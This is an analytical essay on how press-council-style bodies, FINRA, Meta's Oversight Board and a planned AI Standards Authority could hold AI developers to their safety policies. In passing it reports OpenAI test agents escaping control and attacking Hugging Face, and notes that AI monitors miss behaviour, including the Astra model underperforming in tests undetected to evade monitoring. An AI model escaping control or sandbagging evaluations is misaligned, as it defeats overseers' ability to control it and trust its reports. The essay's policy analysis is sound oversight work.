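California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been investigating OpenAI since September, and his office announced on 1 October 2026 that it was also monitoring how well the wider AI industry complied with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

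The lawsuit is about the Hugging Face attack rather than the missing tiers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI actually removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

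About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and that it had worked constructively with the attorney general. The state's allegations have not yet gone to trial.

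The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of an unlawful business practice. It probably built the case on the older laws partly because SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged practices. Another likely reason is that OpenAI's legal policy applies mainly to released models, and the attack came from experimental ones.

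The fines could be small or enormous, depending on what the court counts. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted 80 incidents, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If a court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total penalty could be far higher. California courts counted misleading communications separately in a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic implants, and the company had to pay $302 million.

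An earlier dispute about the same attack concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In July, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models responsible seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. Johnston agreed, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, so removing those safeguards for a test could breach the framework. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached that level, and no outsider had the power to make it answer.

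California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. If the state is right, a voluntary body that cannot demand documents would have learned even less, just as the Press Complaints Commission learned little when it wrote to the News of the World about phone hacking.

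### When the developer changes the policy

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their abilities. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. It now plans to delay development only in narrower circumstances, mainly when it is ahead of its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

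Anthropic gave several reasons besides its argument that a pause by one company would leave the least careful developers in front. Model testing was less exact than the company had hoped, so it often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slower to regulate than it had expected. One company might also be unable to achieve the old policy's strongest security measures without government help.

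Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, saw the change as evidence that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He welcomed some of the new reporting but worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment triggering an alarm.

Anthropic was open about the change and published its reasons. That is better than keeping the promise on paper while ignoring it, or reinterpreting it on the day of a release. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one when competition had become intense. People who had relied on the promise, perhaps including employees who joined because of it, had no say in the decision.

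A complaint about the change could not have succeeded under SB 53. The Act allows changes as long as the company publishes a justification, and Anthropic has a separate compliance document for California anyway. Under consumer law, a company can usually change a promise about its future conduct if it tells people clearly, although it may still be liable for what it said while the old promise was in force.

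OpenAI wrote an exception into its policy in advance, so it would not need to change the policy suddenly. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are more demanding than those in SB 53, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

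A rule against weakening a policy would lead developers to promise less to begin with and make it harder for them to drop a test that had proved useless. A waiting period would be less drastic. If developers had to publish a change 30 days before using it, instead of up to 30 days afterwards, critics could at least object while the old policy still applied.

### Complaints from inside the company

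Employees are often the only people who know that a developer has skipped a test or ignored a result. Insiders also helped expose misconduct in the press. In 2010, Sean Hoare, a former News of the World reporter, told the New York Times that phone hacking had been common at the newspaper. The Press Complaints Commission had failed to discover this.

AI companies have sometimes made it hard for staff to speak out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they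 worried about were not illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

SB 53 partly closes this gap. Because it makes breaking a safety policy illegal, an employee who reports a breach is now reporting a violation of the law. A developer must not punish "covered employees" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and senior managers every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with a director or manager who is accused in it.

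The rules on evidence favour the employee. An employee who claims retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to how they were treated. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. Employees who win can also recover their legal fees.

But the protection has three important limits:

- It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to see a safety test fail must rely on California's general whistleblower law.
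- It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. It does not mention journalists, campaign groups or outside evaluators such as METR.
- An employee who reports a broken promise is protected only if the promise has legal force. A breach of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would qualify, but a breach of the older Preparedness Framework might not.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why the second limit matters. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

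The researchers reject that account and say OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent to METR and what OpenAI's rules said. A company has good reason to control some of this information because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But an evaluator can do little to check a developer's statements if employees could lose their jobs for answering its questions candidly.

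The three were safety researchers, so they may well have been employees covered by SB 53. That would not be enough to protect them, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. They would probably have to show that they had also raised a danger or violation with the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person at OpenAI, and that this contributed to their dismissal.

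## What bodies could hold AI developers to their policies?

When OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, no independent body was responsible for deciding whether the company had followed its own rules. Bodies in other industries already do parts of that job, and companies and politicians proposed several new ones for AI during 2026. These bodies can be compared by who founded and funds them, whether companies can refuse to join, what they can see, what they can order, and who can complain to them.

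### Meta's Oversight Board

The technology industry's closest equivalent to a press council is the Oversight Board of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a kind of supreme court for Facebook posts in 2018, and the board began taking cases in October 2020. Its early members included Alan Rusbridger, who had edited the Guardian when it exposed phone hacking.

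Meta is the only funder of its Oversight Board. It put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decide not to add more. Meta also chose the board's first four co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members.

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board if Meta has removed their post or refused to remove somebody else's, once they have tried Meta's own appeals process. Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a small number that raise wider issues. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. Nearly everyone who appeals to the board gets no ruling, whereas IPSO screens every complaint for a possible breach.

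In each case, the board asks whether Meta followed its own published rules and values, and whether the result is compatible with international human rights standards. Meta must follow the board's decision to restore or remove a post unless doing so would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and practices. Meta does not have to adopt these recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

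By December 2025, Meta's Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations and reported that Meta had implemented 75% of them. This is a better record than critics of a company-funded body might expect, but the figure is the board's own and counts easy and difficult changes equally. One early recommendation was to translate Facebook's rules into Punjabi, which cost Meta far less than changing how it ranks or promotes posts would have.

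In the board's most famous case, Facebook had departed from its own policy. It suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. The board agreed that a suspension was justified, but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

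The same case showed how little the board could force the company to disclose. The board sent Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. Facebook also failed to explain a programme called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent people extra review before removal. The board learned from the Wall Street Journal how large the programme was, and later complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

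The Oversight Board also cannot stop Meta from changing its rules. In January 2025, Meta loosened its policy on hateful conduct and ended its American fact-checking programme. Three months later, the board criticised the changes as hasty but could not reverse them. An outside body for AI would face the same problem when a developer withdrew a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The Oversight Board can at least refer to human rights standards, which Meta cannot rewrite, but AI safety has no equally settled outside standard.

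Members of Meta's Oversight Board have argued that AI companies should accept similar oversight. No large developer appears to have done so for its safety policy, including Meta. The board rules on posts, some of them made with AI, but not on how Meta tests its models for dangerous abilities. A promise to obey rulings on safety would be much harder to make and to keep, because delaying a model could cost a developer a lot of money, while restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing.

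### How FINRA differs from a press council

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have looked to finance for a model instead. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body with binding rules and penalties that operates under government supervision. The firms fund it through fees, much as newspapers fund IPSO, but the two bodies have little else in common.

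FINRA membership is compulsory in practice. Congress provided for associations of this kind in 1938, and federal law now requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to one. A broker that left FINRA would generally have to close, whereas Richard Desmond stopped paying the Press Complaints Commission after falling out with it and carried on publishing.

FINRA can also demand documents and sworn testimony from its members, and can bar people from the industry if they refuse. Unlike IPSO, which has never fined anyone, FINRA imposes large penalties. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for giving them false or misleading information.

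Investors can complain to FINRA about a broker, and FINRA decides whether to investigate. A customer who wants compensation can usually force the firm into arbitration run by FINRA. A firm that does not pay an award risks suspension. Few press councils offer complainants anything comparable.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution probably barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a small brokerage, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power on its own. A compulsory regulator for AI would probably also need a public agency above it. A voluntary one could impose only the penalties its members had agreed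 to in a contract, as IPSO's members have.

FINRA mostly enforces rules that apply to every firm, so a close AI equivalent would need a common standard in place of the developers' separate policies.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected its funding to "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. The same month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA.

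According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also mentioned reports that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to settle on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

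OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

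The Authority would have no statute, compulsory membership or supervising agency, the features that make FINRA strong. Formally, it would be closer to IPSO, another body that the largest companies in an industry set up for themselves after a plan involving the state failed.

Its planned tasks, as 李 lists them, are nevertheless broader than a press council's:

- support outside testing of models before release
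- set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily
- accredit independent auditors

The Authority's work on existing commitments matters most for safety policies. If it had spelled out what a High cybersecurity rating requires, OpenAI and the Midas Project would have had less room to disagree about GPT-5.3-Codex. But a body that interprets commitments may not punish companies for breaking them. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The reported plans also include no way for employees, campaigners or members of the public to complain.

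The Authority's working group has also not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. If it did, it could discover a breach without waiting for someone to report it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubt that the Center has enough resources.

The group has discussed candidates to lead the Authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's centre. Some people on the group's list had not been approached, so it reflects the founders' hopes more than who is likely to run the Authority.

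The founders hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have opened by early December. In October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation. Permission would make the Authority look more official, but only Congress could require developers to join it, as brokers must join FINRA.

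### The White House accord and its auditors

While the three companies were planning the Authority, the White House got a wider group to sign a less ambitious accord. Trump published it on 29 September, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies accepted that they should have internal controls on their models, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

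The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each company should also have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. All of this is still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

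Outsiders will be able to check whether a company hired an auditor on time, but they will find it harder to judge the quality of the audit, because each company can largely decide what the auditor examines. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

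The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but predicts that no company will slow down until safety failures cost more than racing ahead earns. An editor makes the same calculation about a risky story. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

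A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now follows up on the accord. Clayton chairs it, and one of his deputies is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. In October, its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has 120 days from that meeting, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

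The administration may have more power over developers than the accord suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on the basis of "unspecified criteria". A blocked release is a far heavier penalty than anything a press council can impose. But a company cannot plan to meet criteria it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is treating rivals equally. ARI proposes instead that companies continue to write their own safety policies and that the federal government hold every large developer's published policy to minimum standards.

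### Verification organisations and AVERI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers had published fuller safety policies, but these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits", numerical thresholds, or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the text of the policies supports its criticism about thresholds.

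Governments could make audits more independent by licensing private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. A developer would choose a verifier, pay it and give it access, and the verifier could refuse or withdraw certification. The basic scheme does not include a process for public complaints.

California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025 that stalled that year, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. Ireland made a similar bargain with newspapers, which got credit in court for following the press code. Representative Lori Trahan has brought the idea to Congress in her FRONTIER Act, which has not passed.

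The reward carries a risk that Ireland's did not. In an Irish defamation case, the court looked at how the newspaper had handled the story in question. A certificate covers a developer's general practice, so a company could fall short in one case and still escape liability to the people it harmed. But a weaker reward would give developers less reason to apply, since applying would mean letting outsiders inspect their most valuable secrets.

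Verifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories had to commission pollution audits, and normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. Many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

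Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so the gain could be smaller for AI. The gain is still strong evidence that who appoints and pays an auditor affects the result. The White House accord lets the developer do both. A body such as the Standards Authority could instead assign auditors and collect the fees, which would make auditors more independent than accreditation would.

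The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes such audits and develops methods for them. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with $7.5 million, including donations from current and former employees of AI companies. AVERI does not audit developers itself, so it has no members, cannot demand documents and does not decide complaints.

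AVERI and its collaborators have proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, auditors get limited time and access, much as the best outside testers of AI models do now. At the highest, the evidence would have to be good enough for rival governments to rely on it under a treaty. Readers who knew an audit's level would know how much the auditors could have found, which they can't learn from the word "audited" alone.

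| Body | Founders and funding | Membership | What it can see | What it can order | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Meta | Voluntary, and only Meta takes part | What Meta provides | Posts restored or removed | Users of Meta's platforms |
| FINRA | The brokerage industry, through fees | Compulsory for most brokers | Documents and sworn testimony | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Investors |
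| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Undecided | Not announced | No procedure reported |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company hires its own | Voluntary | What the company agrees to show | Nothing | Nobody |
| Verification organisations (proposed) | Private bodies, paid by developers | Voluntary in SB 813, with a legal reward | What certification requires | Loss of certification | No role in the basic scheme |

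AVERI is missing from the table because it does not oversee any company.

### Would the founders control it?

Three of the companies that most need watching would set up the Standards Authority, and the industry would probably pay for it. The companies could write standards they already meet. The British press offers a precedent, since Ramsay and Barnett found that most of IPSO's rules came from the publishers' own plan.

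In September 2026, the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, warned against the idea, citing financial self-regulation. An episode from FINRA's history gives this warning some support. In 1994, two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. In 1996, the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor, the self-regulator that was supposed to police the dealers, had known of the problem and failed to act properly, partly because the dealers had too much influence over it.

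Defenders of self-regulation can point out that the system recovered from this episode. The SEC made the association spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and give the public a bigger role in running the association. Public representatives now outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. The system recovered because a public agency could investigate the regulator and force it to change. The Standards Authority, as planned in September, would have no such agency above it, so the episode supports FINRA more than it supports the Authority.

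Supporters can also reply that without an industry body there may be no body at all, since Congress has been deadlocked. Hassabis's point about money is also serious, because a regulator that cannot afford the people and computers to test a model will have to rely on the developer's word. Industry can fund a body without controlling it, as Britain's Advertising Standards Authority shows. A fixed levy, a board with an outside majority, and a rule that founders cannot veto a standard would help keep such a body independent.

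### Smaller rivals and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to his largest competitors writing them.

Part of his objection is about cost. If certifying a model cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. FINRA reduces this problem by basing part of its fees on a firm's revenue, and the Standards Authority could do the same. It could also exempt companies whose models are well below the danger threshold, much as California's law exempts smaller developers from its main duties.

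Exempting some developers also carries a risk. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. But the Authority would set that threshold, and its founders would gain if it brought in a rival. If Meta then refused to join, the Authority would have the same problem the Press Complaints Commission had with Desmond.

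Antitrust law is meant to prevent this kind of abuse, and American standards bodies have broken it. In the 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a safety device for boilers. An employee of its main competitor sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and helped draft a letter that implied Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The competitor's salespeople then showed the letter to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme or profited from it.

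The Standards Authority could reduce that danger by keeping developers' staff out of decisions about other companies' models, as IPSO keeps serving editors off its Complaints Committee. Agreements about when to release models are harder to protect. If three competitors promised to delay releasing any model until it passed a common test, the public might be safer, but a court could treat their promise as an agreement to limit supply. FINRA faces less legal risk because courts have held that antitrust law sometimes gives way where the SEC closely supervises an activity.

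Developers could also ask Congress for an exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill, backed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption would help companies warn one another about an attack, but it would probably not cover a joint decision to hold back a model or to withhold certification from a competitor.

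## Would a press council's procedure work for AI safety policies?

Neither the planned Standards Authority nor the White House accord gives outsiders a way to complain that a developer has broken its safety policy. A press council's procedure could provide one, but some parts of it suit AI developers much better than others.

| Part of the procedure | What it does for the press | Counterpart for AI developers | Fit |
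|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Lets one panel judge many newspapers alike | Each developer's own policy, with a few common rules | Partial |
| Right to complain | Gives priority to people in the story | Anyone who can identify a promise and evidence of a breach | Poor without new rules |
| Access to evidence | Relies on reporters' notes and written answers | Test records and internal decisions | Poor without new powers |
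| Adjudicators | Combines industry experience with outside members | Technical experts without ties to developers, plus lay members | Partial |
| Correction | Puts a false statement right | An amended system card, or a test run late | Good for documents only |
| Published finding | Embarrasses editors in front of readers | Informs customers, investors and regulators | Good |
| Membership | Binds publishers by contract, if they join | A long contract, with funding paid in advance | Uncertain |

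A panel's chances of reaching a sound decision would also depend on what the developer had promised.

### Three kinds of promise

Developers promise to publish things, follow certain processes, and keep risk below some level. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains all three kinds of promise.

Promises to publish are the easiest to rule on. OpenAI says it will publish details of its risk assessments when it launches a model. A panel can compare the launch date with the date of the system card, then read the card. The panel may have to decide what counts as "details", but press councils regularly interpret phrases like "due prominence". Outsiders can't check every such promise, though. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, and only its staff know for certain when the 30 days began.

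Checking whether a developer kept its promises about process requires its internal records. Before OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model, it is supposed to write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. With access to OpenAI's records, people without technical training could check that this document exists, predates the release, and covers both points.

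A complaints panel would find it much harder to judge promises about the level of risk. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above "acceptable levels". Its framework gives no figure for what is acceptable, and the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Qualified experts could disagree about the same test results, so a part-time panel would rarely have good grounds to overrule the company.

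IPSO handles a similar problem by asking mainly whether a newspaper took care. An AI panel could likewise ask whether the developer ran the tests it had planned, whether the results reached the decision-makers, and whether anyone who discounted a worrying result explained why. OpenAI's framework supplies some standards for this. For example, it treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as showing the least the model can do, because better techniques may later reveal more. A panel could check whether staff had applied that principle to a particular model.

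This approach would turn many disputes about risk into disputes about process, which a panel can handle. But a company can take care and still misjudge the risk. If a panel rejected a complaint, the developer might advertise the ruling as proof that its model was safe, so each ruling should state clearly that the panel had not assessed the danger itself.

### One code or many?

A shared code lets editors learn from rulings against other newspapers. Anthropic would learn much less from a ruling on Google's alert thresholds, because its own policy works differently. But Canada's press council works without a common code.

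Developers may eventually agree on more. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared AI safety standards. But a common code with technical requirements is probably years away. In a commentary on OpenAI's earlier proposals for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. There is also no pool of certified assessors.

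A council could start with each company's own policy and add a few common rules that need no new science. Each company would have to identify the firm promises in its policy, who is responsible for them and any dates that apply. If a promise was ambiguous, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the panel would adopt the reading less favourable to the company that wrote it, so that the developer with the vaguest policy didn't get the best record.

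### Who could complain?

IPSO restricts complaints by third parties mainly to protect people in the news, who may not want an inquiry. IPSO's *Understanding third-party complaints* quotes a rule that the committee should consider the position of "the party most closely involved". When a developer skips a test, there is usually no such person to protect, so an AI council could accept complaints from anyone, as Catalonia's press council does for its whole code.

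Letting anyone complain has its own risks. IPSO received the roughly 25,000 complaints about coverage of the Southbank Centre's chair through a third-party platform, and Press Gazette reported that 8,237 of them concerned the Telegraph's website. An AI council could face similar campaigns, and rival developers might use complaints to delay a competitor or learn its secrets. The council could reduce these problems by grouping complaints about the same issue, as IPSO does when it chooses a lead complainant. Complainants would have to name the promise they believe was broken, give some evidence of a breach and disclose who was paying for their work.

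Under IPSO's rules, it "may, but is not obliged to" consider a complaint. An AI council would probably need some discretion too, but it should publish a short reason for each rejection, because the developers it oversees would be paying for it and outsiders would have good reason to suspect unexplained rejections. IPSO would struggle to do this for thousands of complaints a year, but a council overseeing a dozen developers should manage.

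Employees are likely to have the best evidence and the most to lose by giving it. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report some concerns, but not when they report to a private complaints council. Developers could agree in their contract with the council not to punish staff who give it evidence, but a dismissed employee might not be able to enforce that contract. Changing the law to cover reports to the council would protect staff more reliably.

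### Getting the evidence

IPSO can ask a newspaper for its notes, and often that is enough. An AI council would need records of which tests the staff ran, what they found and who approved the release, and some of these records may not exist. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. If developers did this, a council would at least have a dated document to request. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which would contain a complete, evidence-based argument about risk.

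The council would also need a contractual right to see these documents during ordinary complaints. IPSO has no such right. Requests alone are unlikely to work if, as the California Attorney General alleges, OpenAI withheld details of incidents even under subpoena.

IPSO's committee uses only written material that both sides have seen, and this rule would also have to change. It is fair when the material is a reporter's notebook, but a developer could not safely show a campaign group how to get round its model's safeguards. The panel could instead read sensitive documents on the company's premises and appoint an independent expert to challenge them on the complainant's behalf. British courts use security-cleared lawyers in a similar way in some national security cases. Complainants would have to trust arguments they could not hear, so the panel should use this procedure only for material that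 could help an attacker.

Even with full access to a developer's records, a panel might not get a complete account of what happened. Johnson reports that evaluators including METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. These monitors can sometimes miss what a model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A developer might therefore give a panel everything it has and still leave out the most important event, whereas a newspaper normally knows what its reporter did, even if it won't tell the council.

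### Finding qualified adjudicators

Lay members of a press council can judge whether an article supports its headline. They could also judge most disputes about an AI developer's promises to publish, and many about its promises on process. Disputes about risk would require panel members who can tell a serious safety evaluation from a superficial one, even if the panel applied a test of reasonable care.

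Few such people are entirely independent of the developers, and experts change jobs quickly. Of the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, two joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and Ziosi and colleagues list a third who now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. IPSO handles a similar problem by excluding serving editors but allowing members with industry experience. An AI council could exclude developers' current staff and shareholders, and require members to wait a year or two after leaving before they join a developer. Strict rules would make recruitment harder, and the council would have to pay well enough to compete.

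*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends fixed, staggered terms for adjudicators, protection from removal without good cause, irrevocable funding, and published reasons for each decision. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they know this model from the inside and have an interest in promoting it. Their proposals address a weakness of the old Press Complaints Commission, whose members knew that an annoyed publisher could stop funding it.

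A council would also depend on the developer's safety staff, because they would write most of the records it read. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model is too dangerous. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's leadership appointed the group and that its members had no protection against removal. Caputo proposed that the board approve appointments and that the company give the group a separate budget. Those changes would make it easier for staff to record an inconvenient opinion, which a complaints panel could later read.

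### Running the Astra complaint through the procedure

Suppose the Midas Project had sent its complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers to a council with IPSO's rules on 14 September 2026, the day Fortune reported the complaint. All three system cards were less than four months old, so the complaint would have been in time. The council's staff could also have identified a possible breach from the text of OpenAI's policy.

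Midas might still have failed at the first stage. IPSO lets third parties complain about a significant inaccuracy, but Midas was complaining about something OpenAI had left out. IPSO also accepts complaints from representative groups affected by a breach, but Midas is not one. It could have argued that OpenAI was inaccurate when it publicly said it was confident it had complied, but that would be an awkward way to raise the omission. Under rules like Catalonia's, the complaint would have gone forward without this difficulty.

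OpenAI would then have had up to 28 days to reach a settlement. A settlement suits this case well because OpenAI could easily have added the tiers to the system card. It already amends the card and keeps a public change log at the top. On 22 September, for example, it corrected Astra's scores on a test of medical answers because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly. None of the changes logged up to 29 September concerned the risk tiers. A settlement would have given readers the missing information, but it would not have determined whether the policy required OpenAI to publish it, and the same dispute could have arisen over the next model.

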